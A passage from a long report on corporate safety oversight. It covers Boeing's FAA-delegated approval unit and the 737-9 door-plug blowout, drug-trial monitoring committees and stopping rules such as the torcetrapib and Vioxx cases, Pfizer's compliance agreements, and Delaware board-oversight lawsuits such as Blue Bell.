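If Boeing designs a new door latch, for example, the design team works out which FAA rules apply and which tests will show that the latch meets them. An engineer from a separate group at Boeing, called the ODA unit, watches the tests and reads the results. If the latch passes, she approves it on the FAA's behalf; otherwise, the team has to change it. Other members of the unit inspect finished aircraft. The law treats a member as separate from Boeing while she does this work, and a team of FAA staff oversees the unit. But Boeing pays her salary, and she may also have an ordinary engineering job there.

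Delegation gives the FAA the inside knowledge that Ayres and Braithwaite valued in company inspectors. It also creates a conflict of interest like that of the pollution auditors in Gujarat, who relied on the plants they audited for future work. Boeing's unit has more than 1,000 members, so the FAA could not easily do the work itself.

In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and business divisions, and a year later it appointed an ombudsperson to help members with complaints. The FAA panel thought the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but found that Boeing could still punish members through their pay or layoff ranking. Some members who had raised concerns said their bosses had treated them differently afterwards or moved them to work they had not asked for. Some engineers formally had new supervisors but rarely dealt with them and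 still answered to the old ones. Members' ordinary supervisors also took part in the yearly audit of their work for the FAA.

A unit member who refused to approve something could not always count on the FAA's support either. FAA staff told the panel about cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting them.

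### Why airline crashes became rare

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's. The FAA then paid for a national reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

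Airlines went further in the late 1990s, when they joined the FAA, unions and manufacturers, including Boeing, in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. The team studies the causes of past crashes, chooses the measures that seem likely to save the most lives, and asks its members to adopt them voluntarily. It later began using pilots' reports and flight data to find problems that had not yet caused a crash.

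The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. In February 2009 a crash near Buffalo killed 50 people. From then until January 2025, no accident on a US passenger airline killed more than one person.

The FAA attributes the fall to new aircraft and regulations as well as the safety team. Airlines installed equipment that warns pilots about mountains and other aircraft, simulators improved, and after the Buffalo crash Congress required new airline pilots to have more experience. All the major airlines took part in the team, so, as with the nuclear operators' institute, there is no good comparison group. The requirement for a safety management system explains little of the fall because it took effect in 2018, although some airlines had adopted one earlier. Pilots' reports probably helped, since they revealed mistakes that nobody else could have seen,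 but it is impossible to say how much.

Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, then reviewed data from October 2021 to December 2024 and counted 15,214 times that an airliner and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

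### What Boeing's safety committee can do

Boeing's board set up a temporary committee in April 2019 to review how the company designed aircraft, and created the permanent Aerospace Safety Committee later that year. Its first chair was Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral. Later members have included David Joyce, who used to run General Electric's jet engine business, and Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot and air force general. (The section on court cases covers what the board did before and during the crashes.)

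Boeing's *Aerospace Safety Committee Charter* (2025) limits membership to independent directors, who should, as far as possible, have experience in areas such as aviation, engineering or safety. The committee can hire outside experts at the company's expense. The chief engineer, the chief aerospace safety officer and the ombudsperson for the ODA unit can all speak to the committee in private. It reviews the process for handling employees' safety reports at least twice a year.

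This charter is stronger on information, independence and budget than those of many committees. The committee reviews Boeing's safety work and makes recommendations to the full board, but the charter lists no power to stop production or hold back an aircraft. The board can also remove any member at any time.

The committee also advises on how safety should affect executives' pay. The expert panel calculated that product safety determined only about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. Executives also had to complete training on the safety management system to qualify for a long-term award, but that requirement is easy to meet.

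Boeing's safety committee met 12 times in 2024, according to Fintool's *David Joyce*, a summary of Boeing's filings. Boeing does not publish the minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee changed any decisions.

### Four missing bolts

The 737-9 has openings in its sides for extra exits, which some airlines fill with a panel called a door plug. In September 2023, workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had to repair some rivets next to one of these plugs. Someone opened the plug, which meant taking out the four bolts that stop it from sliding upwards. Boeing's instructions required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and prompted an inspector to check them. Nobody created one. Someone closed the plug without the bolts the next day, while no workers trained to handle doors were on duty, and nobody inspected it.

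After the aircraft went to Alaska Airlines, the door plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch from flight to flight. On 5 January 2024, the plug broke away at 14,830 feet, about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025) shows that Boeing had known about problems with its part-removal records for at least ten years. Boeing revised the instructions for these records 11 times between 2013 and 2023. It added clarifications when workers did not follow the instructions, which grew to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than reasons to create a record. From 2018 to 2023, the instructions came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA, nine of which Boeing had reported itself. Employees also complained about the instructions through Speak Up, the company's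 confidential reporting system.

In June 2023, Boeing opened a formal risk review of part removals under its safety management system. On 24 July it sent all employees a reminder about the paperwork. The review was still going on when workers closed the door plug in September and when the plug blew out in January. Boeing revised the instructions in June 2024 and let only workers with extra training start a removal.

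Boeing therefore found the hazard through its own system several months before it hurt anyone. But the review took too long, and in the meantime the company relied on reminding people of instructions it knew they struggled to follow. The FAA had accepted Boeing's safety management system in December 2020, but at the time Boeing had not fully extended it to the 737 production line.

The FAA missed the pattern too. Five of its inspectors covered the 737 production programme. In the year to September 2023, the agency's audits at Renton recorded 68 possible violations, none involving the removal instructions. The FAA normally destroyed records of violation cases five years after closing them, which made it harder to notice a problem that had lasted ten years. The agency did not audit Boeing's safety management system because the system was voluntary.

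The NTSB blamed the door plug blowout on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and said the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA" (NTSB, *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*, 2025).

After the accident, the FAA audited the 737 production line and found problems with how Boeing controlled its manufacturing, handled and stored parts, and controlled finished products. The *New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Boeing had failed 33 of the 89 product checks in the audit.

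### What managers said and what employees knew

The expert panel had started work in March 2023, ten months before the accident. It read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews, with people ranging from assembly workers to a board member. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Boeing's documents followed international standards, but many employees did not know what the safety management system was for, and many doubted that it would last.

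Speak Up, which Boeing described as a preferred way to report safety concerns, had similar problems. Many employees did not trust it to keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, who did not consistently enter the reports in the system. Managers could also end up investigating complaints from their own part of the company while deciding the pay and promotion of the people involved.

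Boeing seems to have focused more on checking that it had carried out its reforms than on whether they worked. It counted how many employees had completed safety training but did not measure whether they had learned anything. When the panel asked for figures on whether Boeing's measures to protect the ODA unit were effective, Boeing did not provide any. In August 2023 Boeing changed its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", even though Congress had told the FAA to require manufacturers to call safety their highest priority. The panel admitted that such a phrase might be hard to enforce.

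The NTSB's interviews after the accident were consistent with the panel's findings. None of the 15 production staff the agency asked could explain what a safety management system was. This is not very worrying in itself, since a mechanic can report a missing bolt without knowing the term. Most of those interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, and none said anyone had pressed them to do work beyond their abilities. But a few feared reprisals for reporting problems, and one team leader had no faith that his reports would be anonymous.

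Neither inquiry measured how common these views were across the company. The panel relied mainly on interviews, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them first, which may have made them more guarded. The NTSB planned a survey for October 2024 but abandoned it when a seven-week strike interrupted production. It concluded it could not assess Boeing's safety culture and recommended that the FAA set up an independent panel to do so.

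### Boeing's reforms and its position in late 2026

The day after the accident, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s with door plugs until their operators had inspected them. It also stopped Boeing from increasing 737 production, sent more inspectors to the factory and demanded a plan to improve quality. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and was tracking each one.

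Boeing says one of its most important changes is a process it calls *move ready*. An aircraft can't move to the next position on the assembly line until workers have finished certain jobs, unless the company has assessed the risk and has a plan to control it. Previously, each team decided for itself whether to hold an aircraft back. "We were inconsistent in how we were making those choices," Hector Silva, Boeing's vice president of quality, said in an article that Head Topics reposted as *Boeing Targets 47 Monthly 737s by Early 2027*. The company says it has halved the work that crews do out of sequence, like the rivet repair beside the door plug. New workers on the door team must now practise each task ten times under supervision.

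Kelly Ortberg, Boeing's chief executive since 2024, said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025, according to Centre for Aviation's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026). The figure is Boeing's own, but it measures mistakes in the factory, so it is better evidence than the number of people who have taken a course. In June 2025 Homendy said that Ortberg had made many improvements but needed to do more, according to the Oregon broadcaster OPB (2025).

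The FAA has gradually given Boeing more freedom. In July 2026, after an eight-month review, it restored the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). In October it approved the 737 MAX 10, the first commercial aircraft to complete all the requirements of the 2020 reform law (Centre for Aviation, 2026, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*). It had paused that process in late September over a software fault, which it then judged not to be a safety concern (Asianet Newsable, *FAA Clears Boeing’s MAX 10 After Long Wait*). As of 23 November, the FAA still had to complete an audit before Boeing could deliver aircraft from a new 737 assembly line (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

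Boeing has accepted some delay in raising 737 production. In November it was making about 42 a month and had put off its target of 47 from the middle of 2026 to early 2027. It also announced plans to cut 5% of the 50,000 jobs in its commercial aircraft business. After the pandemic, Boeing replaced many experienced workers with people who had never built aircraft, and the NTSB criticised it for not assessing the risk. The new cuts will test whether the safety management system now influences business decisions as well as engineering ones. In 2024 the expert panel found that Boeing had no detailed procedure for deciding which business decisions affected safety.

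### Why the system seems to work better at airlines

It is not quite fair to compare a whole industry that has become safer with one manufacturer that drew attention because of its failures. Other aircraft makers may run the same system well. But an airline should find it easier to do so, for several reasons.

A large airline makes thousands of flights a day, and its aircraft record each one in detail. If a new checklist confuses pilots, the airline may see the problem in the data within weeks and can soon check whether a correction has worked. By contrast, Boeing was building 30 to 38 737s a month before the accident. Workers rarely had to open a door plug, and mistakes that left no paperwork could not be counted.

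Airlines use the same airports and many of the same aircraft, so they can learn from one another's near misses. An airline doesn't gain much by keeping a near miss secret, because a crash on any airline can frighten passengers away from flying. By contrast, a confusing instruction in Boeing's factory mostly affects Boeing, because its main competitor, Airbus, builds different aircraft in different ways.

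Protection for people who report mistakes is also more convincing if the employer does not control it. At an airline, the union and the FAA help decide what happens to a pilot's report. Boeing, by contrast, runs its Speak Up reporting system itself. It also had a joint reporting programme with the machinists' union and the FAA in Washington state, but the expert panel found that such programmes did not cover all Boeing sites and recommended extending them.

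Pilots have an interest in reporting hazards because they will be on board if the aircraft crashes. Members of the Bangladeshi factory committees had a similar incentive. Most people who build aircraft don't fly in them every day, so they have less of this incentive. Boeing employs pilots too, but the expert panel found that their concerns did not consistently reach the most senior decision-makers. Personal risk can't be the only reason people report hazards, though, because airline mechanics and dispatchers also file reports.

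The FAA can ground an airline's aircraft or stop a manufacturer from delivering new ones, so its legal powers don't explain the difference. It doesn't always use those powers on airlines either. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the agency that it had missed required crack inspections on 46 aircraft, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them. But at Boeing the FAA also relies on the company's own employees for many approvals, and before the door-plug accident it knew little about which factory problems kept recurring. The FAA grounded the 737-9 one day after the accident, but for years beforehand it had accepted ineffective corrections to the removal instructions.

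## Drug companies: trial monitoring boards and compliance committees

Drug companies use two kinds of safety committee. A data monitoring committee watches the results of a drug trial while it runs and can recommend stopping it. A compliance committee tries to keep the whole company within the law, and many drug companies have had to set one up after settling a fraud case with the US government. Data monitoring committees have ended trials of drugs that companies hoped would earn billions. Compliance committees have a weaker record, even when the two are compared within the same company.

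### Who monitors a trial

The company that runs a trial, known as the sponsor, usually appoints the data monitoring committee and pays its members. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) recommends that members have no other continuing financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors. The sponsor should also avoid appointing people with strong opinions about the treatment. Most members are doctors who know the disease or how to run trials, and at least one should be a statistician.

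In many trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. The committee, and the statisticians who prepare its reports, are often the only people who can compare the two groups before the trial ends. A sponsor that knew its drug was slightly ahead might change the trial to protect the lead, and doctors who heard it was behind might stop enrolling patients. So company staff can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but they leave before the committee compares the groups. Afterwards, the committee might tell the sponsor only that the trial should continue as designed.

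This arrangement eases the conflict between independence and access to information, because members get the results directly and don't need to work alongside the product team. The FDA admits that some tension remains, since the researchers who know most about a disease have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it.

The committee can recommend stopping a trial if the drug is harmful, if it clearly works, or if the trial is unlikely to show that it works. It can also recommend a smaller change, such as dropping a high dose, excluding patients at particular risk or telling participants about a new danger.

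The sponsor can reject this advice, but it can't easily hide safety problems from the FDA. It must tell the FDA promptly if it stops a trial over safety, and must investigate whether it has to report the harm that led to a committee's recommendation. The FDA also asks sponsors to pass on every safety recommendation, and can request the committee's records after the trial. This resembles the reporting duty that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed for compliance directors, except that here the company has the duty.

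The FDA's 2024 document is still a draft, so *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) remains the agency's official guidance. Both documents only make recommendations, and US rules require a committee only for certain emergency trials in which patients can't give consent. E6(R3), the international standard for running trials, says a sponsor "may consider" a committee (ICH (2026)), but that any committee whose work could affect patients' safety should have written procedures, manage its members' conflicts of interest and document its decisions. Its main part took effect in the EU in July 2025. Many trials are too short or too safe to need a committee. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial plans, cites a finding that 29% of plans approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003 included one.

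### How a stopping rule works

Suppose a company tests a heart drug on two equal groups of patients, one of which gets a placebo, and expects 500 deaths in total. The committee checks the results after every 100 deaths. If the drug does nothing, the first 100 deaths should split roughly evenly, but chance will usually produce some gap. The typical size of this gap, called the *standard error*, is about the square root of the number of deaths, or 10 after 100 deaths. (This shortcut works if the groups are the same size and most patients survive.)

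Researchers often treat a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors as a real effect, because chance alone produces one that large only 5% of the time. But if a committee uses this test at each of five looks at the data, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14.2%, according to calculations by Armitage and colleagues cited in *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter. Five separate trials would produce at least one false alarm about 23% of the time. The risk is lower for five looks at one trial because each look includes the deaths from earlier looks.

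The O'Brien–Fleming method keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early in the trial. For five equally spaced looks, the limit at look *k*, in standard errors, is

2.04 × √(5/*k*)

This gives limits of about 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04, which match those in *Sequential monitoring of clinical trials*, a set of university course notes. Under this formula, a trial stops when the total difference between the groups passes a fixed amount, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains. In this example, the amount is 46 deaths at every look.

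| Look | Deaths so far | Limit in standard errors | Split that passes this limit | Split that passes the ordinary 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 73 to 27 | 60 to 40 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 123 to 77 | 114 to 86 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 173 to 127 | 167 to 133 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 223 to 177 | 220 to 180 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 273 to 227 | 272 to 228 |

By the last look at the data, the two tests are almost identical, so even with the early caution, the trial needs only about 3% more patients than one with a single test at the end.

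Pocock's method uses the same limit of 2.41 standard errors at every look. It stops a trial much sooner than O'Brien–Fleming if the drug works very well. In a trial with a 90% chance of detecting the drug's true effect, the chance of stopping at the first look is 21% with Pocock's method and 0.1% with O'Brien–Fleming. But a trial using Pocock's method may need 21% more patients if it runs to the end.

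These limits treat benefit and harm alike, whereas the FDA says a committee should usually need less proof to stop a trial for harm. If 65 of the first 100 deaths were in the control group, the committee should probably wait, because the drug's lead could be luck and a false success could put a useless drug on the market. Few people would want to enrol another patient if those 65 deaths were among patients taking the drug.

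### Why the limits come before the data

A company and its committee can agree on fair stopping limits before a trial because neither knows how the results will turn out. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* says that researchers need to specify the limits before the trial starts. Once results arrive, people can always find a reason for a different limit. A company that has spent years on a drug may ask the committee to wait for one more look at the data, and a member who believes in the drug may agree. If the limit is already in the committee's charter, members who want to stop can point to it, and anyone who wants to continue has to explain why it no longer applies.

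Credit Suisse also set limits on Archegos in advance, but raised them when Archegos exceeded them. A drug company would find this harder, because it can't see the trial's results while it is running and so doesn't know when a looser limit would help. If it changed the rules anyway, the FDA might not trust the trial, and the company needs that trust to sell the drug.

The limits still leave room for judgement. They usually cover only a few outcomes, and patients may suffer harm that nobody predicted. A committee may also let a trial continue despite signs of harm if the drug seems to be saving more people than it hurts. Statistical methods let a committee change when and how often it checks the data during a trial without raising the chance of a false alarm, provided that the results don't influence the decision to check again.

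### Torcetrapib and Vioxx

The patents on Pfizer's best-selling drug, Lipitor, were due to expire, and the company hoped to replace the income with torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol. On 30 November 2006, its chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important drugs of its generation. Two days later, the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients recommended stopping the trial. Eighty-two patients taking torcetrapib with Lipitor had died, compared with 51 taking Lipitor alone. Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug the same day, after spending about $800 million on it.

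With 133 deaths, the standard error is about 11.5, so the gap of 31 deaths was about 2.7 standard errors. That would not have passed the O'Brien–Fleming limit at either of the first two looks in the example above, which shows why committees need a lower threshold for harm. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter and colleagues, 2007) later reported final totals of 93 and 59 deaths, which supported the decision.

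Pfizer gave up enormous expected revenue from torcetrapib on the advice of a committee it could legally have ignored. But it had little to gain by refusing, because the FDA would eventually have seen the deaths and the hospitals' ethics boards could have withdrawn their approval. The case fits the prediction from the release example that an advisory panel with good evidence can do nearly as well as one with a veto when the company would also suffer from the harm.

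The committee for VIGOR, a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, did worse. The trial compared Vioxx with an older drug, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, mainly to see whether Vioxx was gentler on the stomach. By November 1999, 79 patients on Vioxx had died or had serious heart problems, compared with 41 on naproxen, according to *Timeline: The Rise and Fall of Vioxx* (Prakash and Valentine, 2007), published by the US broadcaster NPR. That gap is about 3.5 standard errors, wider than the gap that ended the torcetrapib trial. The committee voted in December to continue the trial.

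The committee had a defensible reason. Naproxen might have been protecting patients' hearts, as aspirin does, and the trial had no placebo group that could settle the question. But the trial also had no plan for analysing heart problems, and the committee asked Merck to write one when the results were already worrying. Under the new plan, Merck stopped counting heart problems about a month before it stopped counting stomach problems. As a result, the first published article left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The full count was 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

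The committee's chair had a financial interest in Merck. A disclosure form he filed in early 2000, after the vote, showed that he and his wife owned more than $70,000 of its shares. Merck also hired him as a consultant around the time the trial ended. There is no evidence that these ties affected his judgement, but they gave critics a good reason to doubt the decision. Under the FDA's draft guidance, someone with those shares should not serve on the committee.

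Stopping VIGOR in December would have shortened it by only a few months. Vioxx was already on the market, and Merck kept selling it for more than four years after the trial's results came out. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after the monitoring committee of a later trial, which unlike VIGOR had a placebo group, recommended stopping because of heart attacks and strokes. A committee that monitors a trial has no control over a drug already on sale, so Merck and the FDA share responsibility for those four years.

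### When a committee contacted the government

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid vaccine was 79% effective in a large US trial. The trial's monitoring committee had seen newer data that suggested a lower figure. It wrote to the company and to US health agencies, including the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had organised the committee. Within hours, NIAID said publicly that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information. According to the *Washington Post*, the committee wrote that the likely figure was between 69% and 74%, and warned that "decisions like this are what erode public trust in the scientific process". Within three days, AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%.

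The committee did not have to persuade AstraZeneca to correct itself, because NIAID could tell the public. A committee set up by the sponsor alone would have had less obvious grounds for going to the government, since confidentiality agreements normally restrict what members can reveal. The correction was small and the vaccine worked well, but the public dispute may have made some people less willing to take it.

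### What committee members say about their work

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened. Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue the trial, so a survey gives a better idea of ordinary practice. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI), a US public-private partnership, surveyed committee members, sponsors and statisticians, who ranked weighing a drug's risks against its benefits as the committee's most important task (CTTI's *DMC Meeting Summary* (2021)).

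Members surveyed said they could work independently and that sponsors almost always accepted their recommendations. This is encouraging, but sponsors can easily accept advice to continue a trial, so it matters more how often they accept advice to stop one. Only 6 of 72 members had received any formal training for the role.

### Compliance committees after a fraud settlement

The US government pays for a large share of the country's prescription drugs through Medicare and Medicaid, its health programmes for older and poorer people. If a company defrauds these programmes, the government can exclude it, so that they stop paying for its products. Under a *corporate integrity agreement*, the health department's inspector general agrees not to exclude the company in exchange for monitoring, usually for five years.

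The company must appoint a compliance officer and a compliance committee of senior managers. It must also train staff, run a confidential hotline, report probable violations and hire an outside organisation to review its work. It can be fined for each day it is late in doing these things. Many agreements also require the board or one of its committees to review the compliance programme and sign a yearly resolution on whether it works.

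This gives the compliance committee an outside supervisor, which many safety committees lack. But it is still a management committee, and some of its members run the divisions whose sales practices caused the trouble. The company also chooses the outside reviewer. The inspector general can object to the choice, which is more protection than the pollution auditors in Gujarat had under the old system, but the reviewer still depends on the company for its fee.

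### Pfizer's four agreements

Pfizer is a useful test because it signed four of these agreements in 16 years. The details below come from the Justice Department's settlement announcements.

| Year | Main allegation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer bought in 2000, hid discounts on Lipitor from Medicaid | $49 million |
| 2004 | Warner-Lambert promoted the epilepsy drug Neurontin for unapproved uses | $430 million |
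| 2009 | Pfizer promoted the painkiller Bextra and three other drugs for unapproved uses, and paid kickbacks to doctors | $2.3 billion |
| 2018 | Pfizer used a charity to cover Medicare patients' share of the cost of its drugs | $23.85 million |

The first two settlements provide little evidence about Pfizer's own committees, because they mostly concerned a company it had just bought. The 2009 settlement is much more damaging. One of the three other drugs was Lyrica, which Pfizer began selling in 2005, so any illegal promotion of it took place while the 2004 agreement was in force. Michael Loucks, a federal prosecutor, said Pfizer had been breaking the same laws elsewhere in the company while negotiating with his office over Neurontin.

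Whistleblowers exposed much of the conduct. One, a sales representative, had complained internally about how Pfizer was selling Bextra. Pfizer fired him, and he sued under a law that gives whistleblowers part of any money the government recovers. He received more than $50 million. If Pfizer's compliance staff had investigated his complaint properly, they might have stopped the promotion years earlier.

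Pfizer's compliance may have improved after 2009. The 2009 agreement made its chief compliance officer independent of its top lawyer, and a settlement with shareholders provided $75 million for a new board committee on regulation and compliance. Pfizer's 2018 payment was about 1% of its 2009 payment. But some of the conduct behind the 2018 payment happened before the 2009 agreement expired. Prosecutors had also become less likely to bring cases over promoting drugs for unapproved uses, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that free speech protects some such promotion when it is truthful. Nobody can know how Pfizer would have behaved without the agreements, so its record shows only that they did not reliably prevent misconduct.

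The threat of exclusion from Medicare, which backed the agreements, was also weaker than it looked, because ending payment for all of Pfizer's drugs would hurt patients as well as the company. In *Feds found Pfizer too big to nail* (2010), Griffin and Segal of CNN reported that prosecutors had let a subsidiary that had never sold a drug plead guilty and accept exclusion, while Pfizer itself kept its access to Medicare. The $2.3 billion payment was a record at the time but less than 5% of Pfizer's revenue that year.

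GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 agreement, which followed a $3 billion settlement, was meant to change incentives directly. It restricted paying US sales representatives according to how much they sold, and required the company to have a way to take back bonuses from executives responsible for serious misconduct. This seems more promising than adding another committee, because a salesperson with no sales target has less reason to mislead a doctor.

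### Marketing codes in Britain and Sweden

In the UK and Sweden, the drug industry enforces much of the law on advertising medicines through its own codes. Companies, doctors and others can complain to a body that the industry's trade association set up. This body rules on the case and publishes the result. The Swedish industry also employs an examiner who looks for violations without waiting for a complaint.

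*Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom and Sweden* (Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari, 2015) examines rulings by the industry's own bodies from 2004 to 2012. These bodies found breaches in 536 cases in the UK and 597 in Sweden, more than one a week in each country. Many involved misleading claims about what a drug could do.

Breach counts are as ambiguous as counts of workplace injuries. In an earlier study of antidepressant advertisements in Sweden, Zetterqvist and Mulinari found that self-regulation missed many misleading claims, so the real number of breaches is probably higher than the recorded number.

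Companies together paid an average of about €765,000 a year in penalties in the UK (0.0051% of the industry's sales) and €447,000 in Sweden (0.014%). That works out at roughly €13,000 per case in the UK and €7,000 in Sweden, which a misleading campaign for a successful drug could earn back in a day.

Embarrassment may matter more to companies than the money. The British authority can publicly reprimand a company, audit its procedures and refer it to the trade association, which can suspend it. In 2023 the association suspended Novo Nordisk, which makes weight-loss drugs, for two years. But cases still arise regularly, which suggests that companies find the penalties for ordinary breaches tolerable. Like the early Responsible Care programme, these codes have demanding standards and small penalties, although published rulings make the codes easier for outsiders to check.

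### Why trial committees have more influence

In December 2006, Pfizer abandoned its most promising drug within a day of hearing from a data monitoring committee. In the same period it was allegedly promoting Lyrica illegally, even though it had a compliance committee and was under government monitoring. Both committees served the same company under the same chief executive, so corporate culture can't easily explain why the results differed.

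The company's incentives are part of the explanation. It could not profit from torcetrapib if the drug killed people, but it could profit from illegal promotion unless someone reported it. The trial committee also had an easier job. It had to decide whether patients in one group were doing worse than patients in the other. A compliance committee has to judge thousands of conversations between salespeople and doctors, and it can be hard to distinguish answering a doctor's question from promoting an unapproved use.

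A data monitoring committee can also compare trial results with a limit that the company accepted in advance. A compliance committee has no such limit to apply when an executive says that a sales campaign is probably legal, and its members may have to choose between trusting a colleague and delaying a launch. Their information often comes from that colleague's department. A data monitoring committee gets the results from a statistician, ideally one who does not work for the company, before the company can interpret them.

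Finally, the FDA examines the trial before the company can sell the drug. A company that conceals deaths could lose its approval, and its directors may face a lawsuit if they ignore signs that a trial is breaking its own rules, as the Clovis Oncology ruling showed. By contrast, a company that markets a drug illegally may face no investigation for years, and can keep selling the drug in the meantime.

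VIGOR had an FDA-regulated sponsor and a committee that could compare the groups, but it had no preset rule for heart problems, and the committee's chair owned shares in the company. Copying only some of the safeguards used in trial monitoring may therefore achieve little. Compliance committees could copy more of them than they usually do. For example, a company could agree in advance to suspend a sales campaign if more than a tenth of its visits were to doctors who rarely treat the condition the drug is approved for. An outside statistician could send the figures to the committee and the inspector general at the same time.

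## Court cases against boards that did not watch safety

Companies rarely publish their board minutes, so outsiders usually can't tell whether directors knew about a danger before it hurt anyone. Shareholder lawsuits can reveal this. In several Delaware cases, shareholders obtained internal records before they sued, a practice the state's judges have encouraged. The records can show what managers told the board about a hazard, when they told it, and how the directors responded.

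This evidence is incomplete because the company picks the documents it hands over, and directors may have discussed a danger that the minutes don't mention. Like official inquiries, lawsuits also don't cover boards that prevented a disaster.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

These lawsuits rely on the *Caremark duty*, named after a 1996 ruling about Caremark International. The duty requires directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the central risks in the company's business, especially the risk of breaking the law. Directors can breach it by never setting up a system for reporting those risks to the board, or by having a system and knowingly ignoring its warnings.

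Delaware's chief justice wrote in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that a board has to "try" (Strine, 2019). Directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, so carelessness is not enough. If the directors of the insulin pump company ask for a report on dosing faults every quarter but misunderstand one of them, they are probably not liable. They may be liable if they never arranged to hear about dosing faults, or if they learned that the pump was giving double doses and knowingly did nothing.

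The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it, and directors rarely want to sue themselves. Shareholders can take over the claim only if they give specific reasons to doubt that a majority of the board could decide impartially. Delaware courts have called such claims possibly the hardest kind of corporate case to win.

The rulings below decide requests by directors to dismiss the case. In ruling on such a request, the judge assumes that the shareholders' specific allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach. If the judge lets the case proceed, the allegations are still unproved, although the minutes and slides quoted in them are real documents.

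### Blue Bell's minutes

In early 2015, ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries infected people with listeria bacteria, and three of them died. The company recalled all its products, shut all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

Blue Bell's managers had received plenty of warnings. Government inspectors had found problems at its plants since 2009, including water dripping into cartons waiting to be filled. The company's own tests found listeria five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Judging by the minutes, almost none of this reached the directors. The board met on 29 January 2014, five days after a laboratory had reported listeria at the Oklahoma plant for the second time that month, but the minutes don't mention the report. Sanitation appears only once in that year's minutes, when a manager said in September that an outside audit had gone well.

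On 13 February 2015 Texas health officials told Blue Bell that they had found listeria in its products. The board met six days later and, according to the minutes, did not discuss the finding. The directors first discussed it on 25 February, two days after the first recall. A month later, as the outbreak spread, they passed a resolution expressing support for the chief executive and his staff.

A lower court dismissed the case because Blue Bell had a sanitation manual and outside auditors, and its managers regularly briefed the board on operations. In the court's view, the shareholder's real complaint was that this system had worked badly. Strine and his colleagues reversed the decision. Managers used the manual and audits to run the plants, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Government inspections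 did not make up for this, because the inspectors' findings went to managers.

The court also examined whether directors were independent. One of them, W.J. Rankin, had worked at Blue Bell for 28 years and owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had led a campaign to name a college building after him. The lower court thought he was independent because he had once voted against letting the chief executive also chair the board. The Supreme Court disagreed because suing someone is much harder than voting against them.

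That vote took place in February 2016, after three deaths and less than a year after the full recall. The board had first decided to separate the two jobs, but when the chief executive threatened to resign, all but two of the directors voted to give him both jobs back.

The ruling let the shareholder seek more evidence. It did not decide whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

### Slides marked "unconfirmed" at Clovis

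Clovis Oncology had no products on sale, and its future depended largely on a lung cancer drug called rociletinib. AstraZeneca was developing a rival drug, Tagrisso. The main measure of success in Clovis's trial was the share of patients whose tumours shrank by a meaningful amount. According to the shareholders, a patient counted under the trial's rules only if a later scan confirmed the shrinkage.

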